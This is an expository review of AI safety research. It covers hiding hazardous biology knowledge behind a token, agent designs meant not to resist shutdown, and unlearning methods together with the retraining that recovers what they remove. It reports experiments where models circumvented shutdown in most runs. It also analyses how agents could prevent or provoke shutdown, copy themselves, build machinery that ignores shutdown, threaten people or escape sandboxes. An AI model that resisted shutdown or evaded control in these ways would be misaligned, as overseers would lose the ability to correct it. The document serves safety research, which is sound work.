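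The full capability still exists on Anthropic's computers, and classifiers would not restrict it if someone stole the model's weights. Anthropic writes that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for example through such a theft.

### Marking hazardous knowledge

A developer can also build two sets of behaviour into the weights themselves. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) proposes token inoculation, which teaches a model hazardous answers together with a marker that keeps them out of its ordinary behaviour. The paper argues that a model refuses more precisely if it knows the answers it should withhold.

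In the method's first training stage, the researchers continue a model's pretraining on hazardous biology texts. They score every sentence for how hazardous it is and put a special token, which has no other use, in front of those above a threshold. In the second stage, they fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions when the token comes just before the response and to refuse when it is absent. They also include ordinary material so that the model keeps its other skills. In deployment, the provider leaves the token out, so the model refuses hazardous questions.

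Lee and colleagues compared this with several unlearning methods, including RMU, and with ordinary refusal training, which used the same refusals and ordinary material but not the hazardous answers. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that their main model, Qwen2.5-14B, answered correctly. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a low score in the first column is good.

| Version | Hazardous biology | General knowledge and ordinary biology |
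|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 |
| Token inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 |

Ordinary refusal training blocked the most hazardous answers but badly damaged the model's performance on much else. The researchers scored each method by the harmonic mean of the share of accuracy on hazardous questions it removed and the share of accuracy on ordinary virology it preserved. Token inoculation scored 0.83, RMU 0.69 and ordinary refusal training 0.42. Token inoculation also scored highest on the four other models they tested.

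The model still refused some questions needlessly. When it had to write out its answers, it refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions and 30.1% of the ordinary virology questions, compared with 94.7% and 48.2% for the model given ordinary refusal training. A legitimate virologist would find both models frustrating, though the first less so.

To test their explanation, Lee and colleagues varied the share of hazardous training answers that were correct from 30% to 100%. Models that knew more of the hazardous material, as measured with the token present, were better at refusing only the hazardous questions. The correlation was moderate (0.54 over 24 training runs), but it is better evidence than a comparison of models that happened to differ, because the researchers set the proportions themselves.

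When the researchers added the token to the question, as a user who discovered it might, the model refused slightly more hazardous questions (88.8%, up from 86.3%). This is probably because it had learned to respond to the token at the start of its own answer, where an ordinary user can't put it. A provider could put it there, presumably for vetted users only, which would give a single set of weights two tiers of access.

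All of this assumes that the provider keeps the weights and controls what goes into the model. Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who hold the weights. Unlike a model with detachable modules, an inoculated model always contains the hazardous knowledge, which its developer has made sure it learned well. The method therefore suits a company that sells access to a model but would be a poor choice for an open-weight release.

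## Agents designed not to resist being shut down

Every safeguard on Fable 5 depends on Anthropic still being able to retrain the model or switch it off. An agent that can send email and run code might be able to interfere with this by persuading an operator to leave it running, copying itself to another computer, or starting a program that keeps running after the agent is shut down. Engineers can block some of these routes with shields and checks on tool calls. But the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that blocking all of them would be difficult and would make the agent less useful, since its usefulness depends on things like web access, text channels and robot limbs.

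The agent could resist shutdown, so its restraint has to come from what it prefers. Here, "prefers" describes only how the agent chooses, whether or not it has feelings about being off.

### The shutdown problem

Theorists often describe an agent by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. Almost any utility function gives the agent a reason to stay on, because an agent can usually do more to achieve its goal while it is running.

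Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It must not deceive or manipulate them, it should repair broken safety measures or report them, and it must preserve the programmers' control as it modifies itself or builds new systems. The paper concentrates on a small part of this, an agent with a shutdown button, and asks for a utility function that meets five requirements:

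1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no reason to look for ways to avoid shutdown. They reject the obvious approach of penalizing the agent for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button, because the agent would still gain by avoiding shutdown and would therefore search for methods that the penalty doesn't cover.

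Experiments give some evidence that real models resist shutdown, but this evidence is easy to overstate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Schlatter and colleagues added that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply.

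Thorstad concludes that the test provides little evidence about whether models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. That seems right, since the models had a task to finish and were not at first told to let the shutdown interrupt it. But the theoretical problem concerns agents that pursue a goal more consistently than these 2025 models did, and a clearer instruction might not stop such an agent from resisting.

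### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility for finishing its job. If it does nothing to influence the programmers, there is a 50% chance that they will press its shutdown button. Influencing them takes effort, which reduces the value of a finished job to 9. Talking them out of pressing the button lowers the chance to 10%, and alarming them raises it to 90%. The best action depends on how much utility the agent gets for shutting down after a press. The table shows the expected utility of each action.

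| Utility of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Provoke the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

If shutting down is worth nothing to the agent, it does best by preventing people from pressing the button (0.9 × 9 = 8.1). If shutting down is worth 20, it does best by getting them to press it. Soares and colleagues point out that this could be very dangerous, because the agent might do harm on purpose to get people to press the button. The agent leaves the button alone only when shutting down is worth about as much as carrying on.

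A fixed reward of 10 stops working when the agent's prospects change. If luck raises the job's value to 30, leaving the button alone yields 20 on average, while preventing the press yields 27.1, assuming the effort still reduces the total by 1. The reward therefore has to change with the agent's expectations.

This is the idea behind utility indifference. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. An AI that wants to survive has a reason to take control of the detonator or the guard, but an AI that is indifferent to the explosion doesn't. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that has taken action a receives a compensating term when someone presses the button:

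f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

U_N is the utility function for the agent's normal goal, U_S is one that rewards shutting down, and E is the expected value. After a press, the agent receives U_S + f(a), which on average equals what it would have expected to get without a press. With the job worth 30, leaving the button alone is now worth 30 whether or not anyone presses it, and influencing the programmers is worth 29. The agent won't give up any utility, however little, to change the probability of a press. After a press, it can no longer affect f(a), so it does best by maximizing U_S, which means shutting down.

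### What the payment leaves open

The compensated agent has no reason to keep its button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery obey shutdown commands would lower normal utility by 0.01 units. If the machinery kept running after a press, U_S would be 1,000 units lower, but f(a) subtracts the expected value of U_S, which cancels that loss completely. The agent therefore avoids the 0.01-unit loss and builds machinery that doesn't obey shutdown commands. This breaks the fourth requirement, and Soares and colleagues doubt that it is easy to fix, because the same cancellation makes the agent indifferent. They say Armstrong's later version avoids this failure but still leads the agent to act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

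The compensation also rewards the agent for arranging its own shutdown after bad news. In an example from the paper, the agent gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, which makes the expected utility without a press 10. The agent would receive the same 10 in compensation after tails, so it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after every bad outcome so that the programmers would press the button.

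Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the expectation might fix the coin problem. They also note that writing U_S means defining "shut down" for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping the machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but taking the building apart could keep the agent running for days.

### The off-switch game

Another approach is to give the agent an incentive to keep its off switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is designed to satisfy a human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

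Let U be the value of the action to the human, where switching the robot off has value 0. A perfectly rational human who knows U allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting for the human's decision is worth E[max(U, 0)]. If the robot decides alone, it can expect at most max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse than deciding alone, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

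For example, suppose the robot gives a 60% chance to U = 10 and a 40% chance to U = −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Real people make mistakes. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to two probabilities, the robot's belief p that the action is better than switching off and the chance r that the human decides rationally. If the human otherwise picks the wrong option and U is either 10 or −10, the three choices are worth:

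- acting: 10(2p − 1)
- switching off: 0
- waiting: 10(p + r − 1)

Waiting is better than acting exactly when r is greater than p, and better than switching off when r is greater than 1 − p. The robot therefore defers only if it trusts the human's judgement more than its own. With p = 0.6 and r = 0.9, waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 2. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) derives a similar condition from a more general model of human error.

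### When the uncertainty runs out

A robot will become more confident as it learns about people. If a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −10, a robot that is 95% sure its action is good can expect 9 from acting immediately. Waiting for a human who judges correctly 90% of the time is worth only 8.5, so the robot bypasses the human. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the incentive to defer weakens if the robot is overconfident or the human is irrational. It also cites work by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that a robot with a good model of an imperfect human can serve that person better by sometimes disobeying.

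If the robot's 95% confidence is accurate, bypassing the human therefore loses little. But people want an off switch mainly in case something goes wrong with the robot, and its confidence may be part of what has gone wrong. The robot would then ignore the switch when people most needed it.

Soares and colleagues raised a related objection before the off-switch game appeared. An agent can be uncertain about its goal and still have a fixed rule for resolving the uncertainty. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing displeasure. The agent seeks to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging them. The programmers' mistake is in the rule, which the agent does not treat as uncertain.

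Thorstad is more optimistic because an agent should treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would be catastrophic. The agent may also care about respecting the request, much as Thorstad's dog drops something disgusting on command although it would rather eat it. This is a good reason to expect compliance from an agent that cares roughly about the right things, but it is less reassuring about an agent that explains evidence away, as Mythos 5 did when it decided that the internet was simulated. Thornley, Roman and colleagues object in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) that the off-switch approach requires an agent whose goal is to maximize the user's utility, which seems to require solving the alignment problem first.

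### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if the agent has learned the wrong goal. It starts from his theorem, restated by Thorstad, about agents whose choices meet six conditions. Such an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) notes that this theorem and similar ones assume complete preferences, meaning that the agent can rank any two outcomes or treat them as exactly equal. Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences.

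A trajectory is everything that happens in one run until shutdown. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. The agent has a preference between two options if it always chooses the same one, and has none if it chooses at random.

Suppose an agent can collect 1 or 2 coins in a short run and 3 or 4 in a long one. A POST agent always takes 2 over 1 and 4 over 3. It chooses at random between 2 coins in a short run and 4 in a long one, and does the same when the long run offers only 3. No utility function can produce this pattern, because the short run with 2 coins would need the same value as both long runs, but the agent prefers one long run to the other. POST therefore doesn't rely on giving shutdown and survival equal values on a single scale,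 as utility indifference does.

Outside a simple test, an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it will run, but it can often change the odds. One of the researchers' test questions concerns a model drafting a mayor's speech:

| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Work on changing the odds | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

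An agent that maximizes its expected score changes the odds of the different run lengths. An agent that is neutral about run lengths leaves those odds alone, because interfering would lower the speech's score from 4 to 3 at one run length and from 9 to 8 at the other. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that POST, together with other conditions, leads to this neutrality. The agent maximizes expected utility but ignores the probabilities of the different run lengths, roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do will affect when they die.

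Another condition is that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that breaks this condition to someone who decides by flipping a coin and then pays to bias the coin. Training for competence will probably remove such behaviour. A more doubtful condition is that resisting shutdown always means giving something up. For every way of resisting, there must be a way of allowing shutdown that has the same possible run lengths, is at least as good for each of them, and is better for at least one. This is plausible when resisting means bribing a guard. But an agent might also copy itself to more computers to get its work done faster, which would make it harder to shut down. The copies would improve its results however long the original runs, so neutrality gives the agent no reason not to make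 them.

A participant in the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee anything about whether an agent creates other agents. The participant adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that people would probably notice them because a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide them. This is better than the position of the compensated agent on the building site, but it depends on people watching and on hiding the copies requiring a sacrifice.

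### Rewarding varied run lengths

To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues use small grids in which an agent collects coins before its time runs out. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times in a series, and in round i it receives this reward for a coin of value c:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, k is the number of possible run lengths, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the current length, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. An agent that spread its earlier choices evenly would have chosen each length (i − 1)/k times, so the exponent measures how far the agent has overused the current one.

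Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent chose the long one in both of the first two rounds. In the third round, the exponent is 2 − 1 = 1 for a long run and 0 − 1 = −1 for a short one, so collecting everything available is worth 0.9 in a long run and about 1.11 in a short one. The agent can't alternate between lengths because it can't remember earlier rounds. It does best by choosing a length at random with equal probabilities and then collecting as much as it can. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximizes this reward over a series of rounds does both perfectly. They call the method DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories".

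Neutrality is the entropy of the run lengths, −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l). With two lengths, this is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose.

In the main grid, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the delay button. Ten agents with an ordinary reward learned to press it almost every time and scored 0.20 on neutrality and 0.94 on usefulness. Ten agents with the DReST reward pressed it about half the time and scored 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness. Developers often won't know m, so the researchers also tested the formula without it. With λ = 0.9, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one run length offered ten times as much as the other.

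### From grids to language models

These first agents only had to learn the grid they were tested on. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones, using two standard learning algorithms. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0 for neutrality with both algorithms, and 0.67 and 0.64 for usefulness. Agents trained with DReST scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, and 0.74 for usefulness with both algorithms. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the randomness probably kept the DReST agents from memorizing them. This side effect is welcome, but results from small grids are weak evidence that neutrality would improve a commercial agent.

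They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of such grids. In 100 test questions, the model could gain more coins by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. The version trained with an ordinary reward did so 91% of the time, and the version trained with DReST did so 47% of the time. That is a large drop, but a model that had only learned to answer at random would also do so about 50% of the time.

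An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test. The researchers trained two larger models on 2,048 questions, each offering a good and a bad result for a short run and for a long one. They then tested the models on 500 questions that were not in the training data, similar to the one about the mayor's speech. The table shows the results before and after training.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Questions where influencing it was the likeliest answer |
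|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

Random answering can't explain these figures, because both averages ended well below 50%. On additional questions, Qwen favoured changing the odds when this improved the score for every run length, as a neutral agent should. Llama was reluctant even then, so it may have learned a cruder rule against interfering with shutdown, which is a fairly harmless mistake for safety.

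A 30% chance of interfering would still be far too high for a dangerous agent. The questions give every probability and cost, and the models only pick a letter. Cullen and colleagues have yet to test DReST on agents that use real software, although they plan to. One pass through 2,048 questions was enough to create the pattern, so someone with the weights could probably remove it with as little training.

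Thorstad mainly objects that neutrality makes agents worse at their jobs. In one of the training questions, a model can write a policy memo that scores 7 in the default time or one that scores 10 if it requests more time. A perfectly neutral model requests more time only half the time, so it averages 8.5. It still gets the maximum score for usefulness, because that measure compares each memo only with others that took equally long. The loss can be arbitrarily large if a longer run offers enough. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in that sense too. Operators could avoid much of the loss by deciding the running time themselves, which they may want to do anyway. Some loss would remain, as with the mayor's speech, which loses half a point on average because the agent leaves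 the odds alone, as the operators want it to.

### Shutdown safety valves

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to cause its own shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) instead proposes giving an AI the main goal of being shut down. The AI's secondary goal is to be helpful, which it pursues only because it can't reach its off switch. If it becomes capable enough to reach the switch, it turns itself off.

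Conitzer imagines two sandboxes, closed computing environments that restrict what a program can affect, one inside the other. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry the developers is enough for the AI to escape it and reach a simple shutdown button between the two. For example, the developers could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as the AI visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could then immediately achieve its main goal of being shut down. To catch an AI that is getting good at manipulating people, the developers could add puzzles about what other people are thinking, which open the inner sandbox when solved.

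Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, describe shutdown-seeking as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. Developers normally have to worry that an AI will avoid a tripwire, but an AI whose goal is to be shut down would try to set it off.

Conitzer also sets out what would have to be true for the valve to guarantee safety. Describe an AI by a list of its ability levels. For every dangerous list c, there must be a list a that is lower in every respect, such that:

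- (a) any AI at or above a can escape the inner sandbox;
- (b) the developers will try an AI between a and c, and finish evaluating it before they try a stronger one;
- (c) that AI will immediately escape and press the button;
- (d) people will then stop building stronger AI.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody builds an AI with abilities c, because an earlier AI will have shut itself down and ended development. The proof is simple, but each assumption is hard to satisfy.

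Assumption (a) requires the developers to anticipate every dangerous ability and to build an exit that is easier to reach than the harm. An AI could help someone make a pathogen just by answering questions, without escaping, so it would need an exit that it could open using knowledge of biology. An exit that opens early enough to be safe might also shut down an AI that a vaccine laboratory could have used.

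Under (b), abilities must not jump from below a to c in one step. A developer that went straight from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, which was about ten times as successful in the Firefox test, would have had no intermediate model to set off the valve. Smaller steps and more frequent tests would help, but they take more time and money.

Assumption (c) concerns what the AI wants, so it brings back the alignment problem in a smaller form. Developers can write "your main goal is to be shut down" in a prompt, but training also shapes what a model does. Conitzer suggests that a model trained to complete every objective it receives might put off shutdown until it has finished its secondary task. It might also change the world first to ensure its shutdown, or help similar AIs shut down in the hope that they would do the same for it. Anthropic's internal research model readily quit in replays when it had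 permission, but quitting an impossible task is much easier than abandoning one that is going well.

Soares and colleagues feared that an AI that wants to be shut down but can't reach the button could threaten people until they press it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. Conitzer suggests that developers could promise to shut the AI down in return for good work, which would give it a peaceful way to reach its goal. The AI would have to believe the promise and expect good work to get it shut down sooner than threats would.

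Assumption (d) is probably the weakest. When an AI shuts itself down, its developers lose a product just as it becomes more capable, and the easiest fix is to strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the AI back on. Conitzer worries that competing developers would do this repeatedly. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, kept releasing stronger models after the break-ins of 2026. An AI may also run safely for years, so that people come to depend on it, and then find its way out. To reduce this risk, Conitzer recommends exits that an AI finds either immediately or never.

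Even if some of the assumptions fail, the valve might still stop a dangerous AI by luck, for instance if an ability the developers anticipated emerges before one they missed. Conitzer therefore proposes adding it to other safety methods. This makes sense if the shutdown goal does no harm when the valve fails, but an AI with a strong goal of being shut down that it can't achieve may be more dangerous than one without that goal. Thornley's neutral agent has no such goal, so neutrality is the safer of the two to add to an agent whose other goals are uncertain.

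## Removing knowledge from a trained model

A model behind a classifier still has the knowledge that the classifier is meant to block. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge from the model itself. Researchers call the subject to be removed the forget domain, and everything the model should stay good at the retain domain. If unlearning worked perfectly, a jailbreak could not extract the removed knowledge, and a developer could publish the weights without publishing that knowledge.

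### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers first needed a way to measure hazardous knowledge without spreading it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost over $200,000 to develop. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The questions cover knowledge close to hazardous knowledge, such as earlier steps in the same line of research or single components of a cyberweapon.

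The experts also had 122 biosecurity questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the unpublished ones. But the questions test only knowledge, and a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a workable plan.

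### Scrambling the model's activity

Li and colleagues' own unlearning method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text through a stack of layers. RMU picks one layer and fine-tunes the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = E[‖h′(x) − c·u‖²] over hazardous texts x + α · E[‖h′(x) − h(x)‖²] over other texts x

Here h(x) is the original model's activity at the chosen layer, h′(x) is the activity of the model being fine-tuned, and E is an average. The vector u is a random direction that the researchers draw once and then keep fixed (*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*). The number c sets how far to push along u, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the activity on every hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, c·u. The second term keeps the activity on harmless text close to the original model's.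 Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the harmless text.

An early version of the method took the model's activity on "You are a novice at [hazardous topic]", subtracted its activity on "You are an expert at [hazardous topic]", and pushed the model in the resulting direction, towards the novice. The later version instead scrambles the activity.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) illustrates the effect with a model meant to forget that a person's father was a florist and their mother was a game developer. If RMU moves the activations for all text about the family to one point, the later layers receive the same input for both parents. The model then has to give both parents the same occupation, or none.

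RMU lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, from 63.7% to 31.2%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from about 58% to 57%. That loss was concentrated in subjects close to the hazardous material, and RMU also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge remained in the unlearned model. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity barely beat chance at picking the right answers. On two test questions, an automated search for jailbreaks succeeded against an original model within 50 steps but was still producing gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps. The Center for AI Safety wrote on its web page *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether".

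The unlearning objective rewards the model for scrambling its activity at one layer but doesn't require the facts to disappear from the weights, so there is little reason to expect that they do. Li and colleagues changed only three layers. They excluded fine-tuning after unlearning from their threat model because a company that keeps its weights private can always apply unlearning last, and they acknowledged that their method didn't address relearning in open-weight models.

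RMU can also fail to remove the knowledge it targets. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes three failed attempts on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In the first, nearly all of the change was to the activity at the first position in the text, which is about 35 times as large as elsewhere. The model got worse at predicting text but still correctly answered every question it was supposed to forget. Excluding that position lowered accuracy on those questions only to 99%. The questions to forget and the questions to retain had the same wording except for the facts, so one term of the objective pushed to change the model's activity on the shared words while the other pushed to preserve it. Hazardous and harmless biology also share most of their vocabulary, which may partly explain why RMU damages neighbouring subjects.

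### Hidden or absent

Researchers can test whether an unlearned model still has hidden knowledge by retraining it on the subject it was meant to forget and measuring how quickly its score recovers. The result is hard to interpret because retraining also teaches the facts, and nobody knows how quickly a model that had really lost them would relearn them.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, such as the years in which various twentieth-century events happened. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts, called T, and tested it on the other 157, called V. Knowing the facts in T doesn't help the model guess those in V, so if its accuracy on V returns nearly to its level before unlearning, the information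 must still have been in the weights.

The retraining works because an unlearning method usually hides all the facts in the same way. RMU, for instance, sends every text in the forget domain to the same point, so training that undoes this for the facts in T is likely to also undo it for those in V. If the method had erased the facts, undoing its other effects would not bring them back.

Deeb and Roger also give an exact definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the correct answer, θ the weights of a model trained in a world where Y is correct, and U the unlearning method, then U removes the information completely if and only if

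I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, someone who examined the unlearned weights, with any tool whatsoever, would learn nothing about which year was right. The retraining test estimates this from one side, since a high score on V proves that the information is present.

They tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One was RMU. Another, gradient difference, trains the model to predict the forget texts badly and the retain texts well. The third trains it on wrong answers. To compare them, Deeb and Roger used

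recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) ÷ (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining).

For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. A model that guesses is right 25% of the time, so if the original model scored 80%, for example, complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 31% (25/80). Even compared with that baseline, the methods had removed very little.

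Deeb and Roger's results do not seem to come from applying RMU badly or too gently. When they ran the same retraining on the unlearned Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had supplied, most of the lost accuracy came back. Retraining also recovered the facts after they increased RMU's strength until accuracy on the retain domain had fallen to 25%.

The results were different for facts that the model had learned only in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it random birth years for invented people and then applied unlearning. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%, about what one would expect if the facts were gone, since a model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which makes them easier to erase. Many tests of unlearning use invented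 facts for convenience and may therefore make a method look much better than it would on real virology.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T might not help the model recover V. To see how serious this problem is, Deeb and Roger trained a model to conceal some people's birth years while still giving others from the same list. They taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to conceal the chosen ones, so the knowledge had to remain intact in the first half. Accuracy on the concealed birth years was 35% before the retraining and 83% after it. The test can therefore detect fairly selective hiding, though perhaps not every kind. It also works only for separate facts, because nobody can divide a skill like programming into two parts so that practising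 one reveals nothing about the other.

The evidence clearly indicates that RMU and similar methods suppress knowledge rather than remove it. The classifiers Li and colleagues used could not have detected this because they read the model's activity, which RMU scrambles, not the weights that produce it. RMU is unreliable even when users can't retrain the model. Deeb and Roger cite work in which people used handwritten jailbreaks to get hazardous information out of RMU models.

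*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that the damage is so easy to repair because RMU mostly changes the model's activity along its principal directions, the ones in which it varies most. Later training easily reverses changes there. The paper proposes a variant of RMU that targets only the minor directions.

### Giving a subject its own parameters

Unlearning is difficult partly because pretraining spreads knowledge of a subject across parameters that the model also uses for other things. Developers can instead control where the model stores the knowledge as it learns. In each training step, an algorithm calculates a gradient, which specifies how each parameter should change to improve the model's predictions of the current text. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which blocks some of these changes depending on the subject of the text.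 Knowledge of the subject then collects in a chosen part of the model, which the developer can delete after training.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. In their most realistic experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to leave it without biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units that process each token. Training then depended on how Wikipedia's own classifier had labelled an article:

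1. On articles labelled as biology, the model used all its parameters to make predictions, but only the reserved ones changed.
2. On a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off. Only the remaining parameters changed, and the model got practice in working without the reserved ones.
3. On all the rest, training was normal and any parameter could change.

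After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

The third group exists because labels are unreliable. Suppose an article about hospitals includes a paragraph on bacteria, and the classifier labels the article as medicine. A developer who filters the training data by label would keep the article, and the model would learn the bacteriology. With Selective Gradient Masking, the reserved parameters already hold some bacteriology from the labelled articles, so they help predict the paragraph. Much of what the model learns from it then goes into those parameters, although the method doesn't force this.

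Shilov and colleagues measured how well this works on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had in effect leaked into the rest of the model. With data filtering, all of it would have leaked. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, although all of these models are tiny.

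The explanation has some direct support. When the researchers ran the trained model with no blocking, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved parameters than English text did. In the remaining parameters, the two languages produced gradients of roughly similar size. Spanish text therefore still changes the rest of the model, and Shilov and colleagues think the direction of these changes may explain why so little knowledge of Spanish ends up there.

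The Wikipedia experiment compared Selective Gradient Masking with two data filters. One removed only biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the model trained with Selective Gradient Masking was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept some knowledge of medicine and chemistry that the model trained with the stricter filter lacked.

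The model learned more slowly, needing 5% to 6% more computation than with ordinary training to reach the same performance on general subjects. For a frontier model, that extra computation costs a lot of money, but much less than a second training run.

Shilov and colleagues then retrained their models on a mixture of biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. This took 13 million tokens of biology after RMU, 85 million after the narrower filter, and 92 million after either the stricter filter or Selective Gradient Masking. The last figure is about two thirds of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original training data (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The model trained with Selective Gradient Masking relearned biology about as slowly as one trained on hardly any, which is much better evidence of removal than a low test score.

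The experiments measured only how well the models predict text, since models this small can't answer WMDP questions sensibly. Biology is also easier to remove than weapons research, which probably makes up far less than 4% of a typical training set. And as with filtering, a user could still paste the missing information into the prompt.

### Several models from one training run

Deleting the reserved parameters removes the model's knowledge of biology, and the researchers can also keep the original version. One training run therefore yields two tiers of access, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but here the public version doesn't need classifiers to guard the knowledge because it has been removed.

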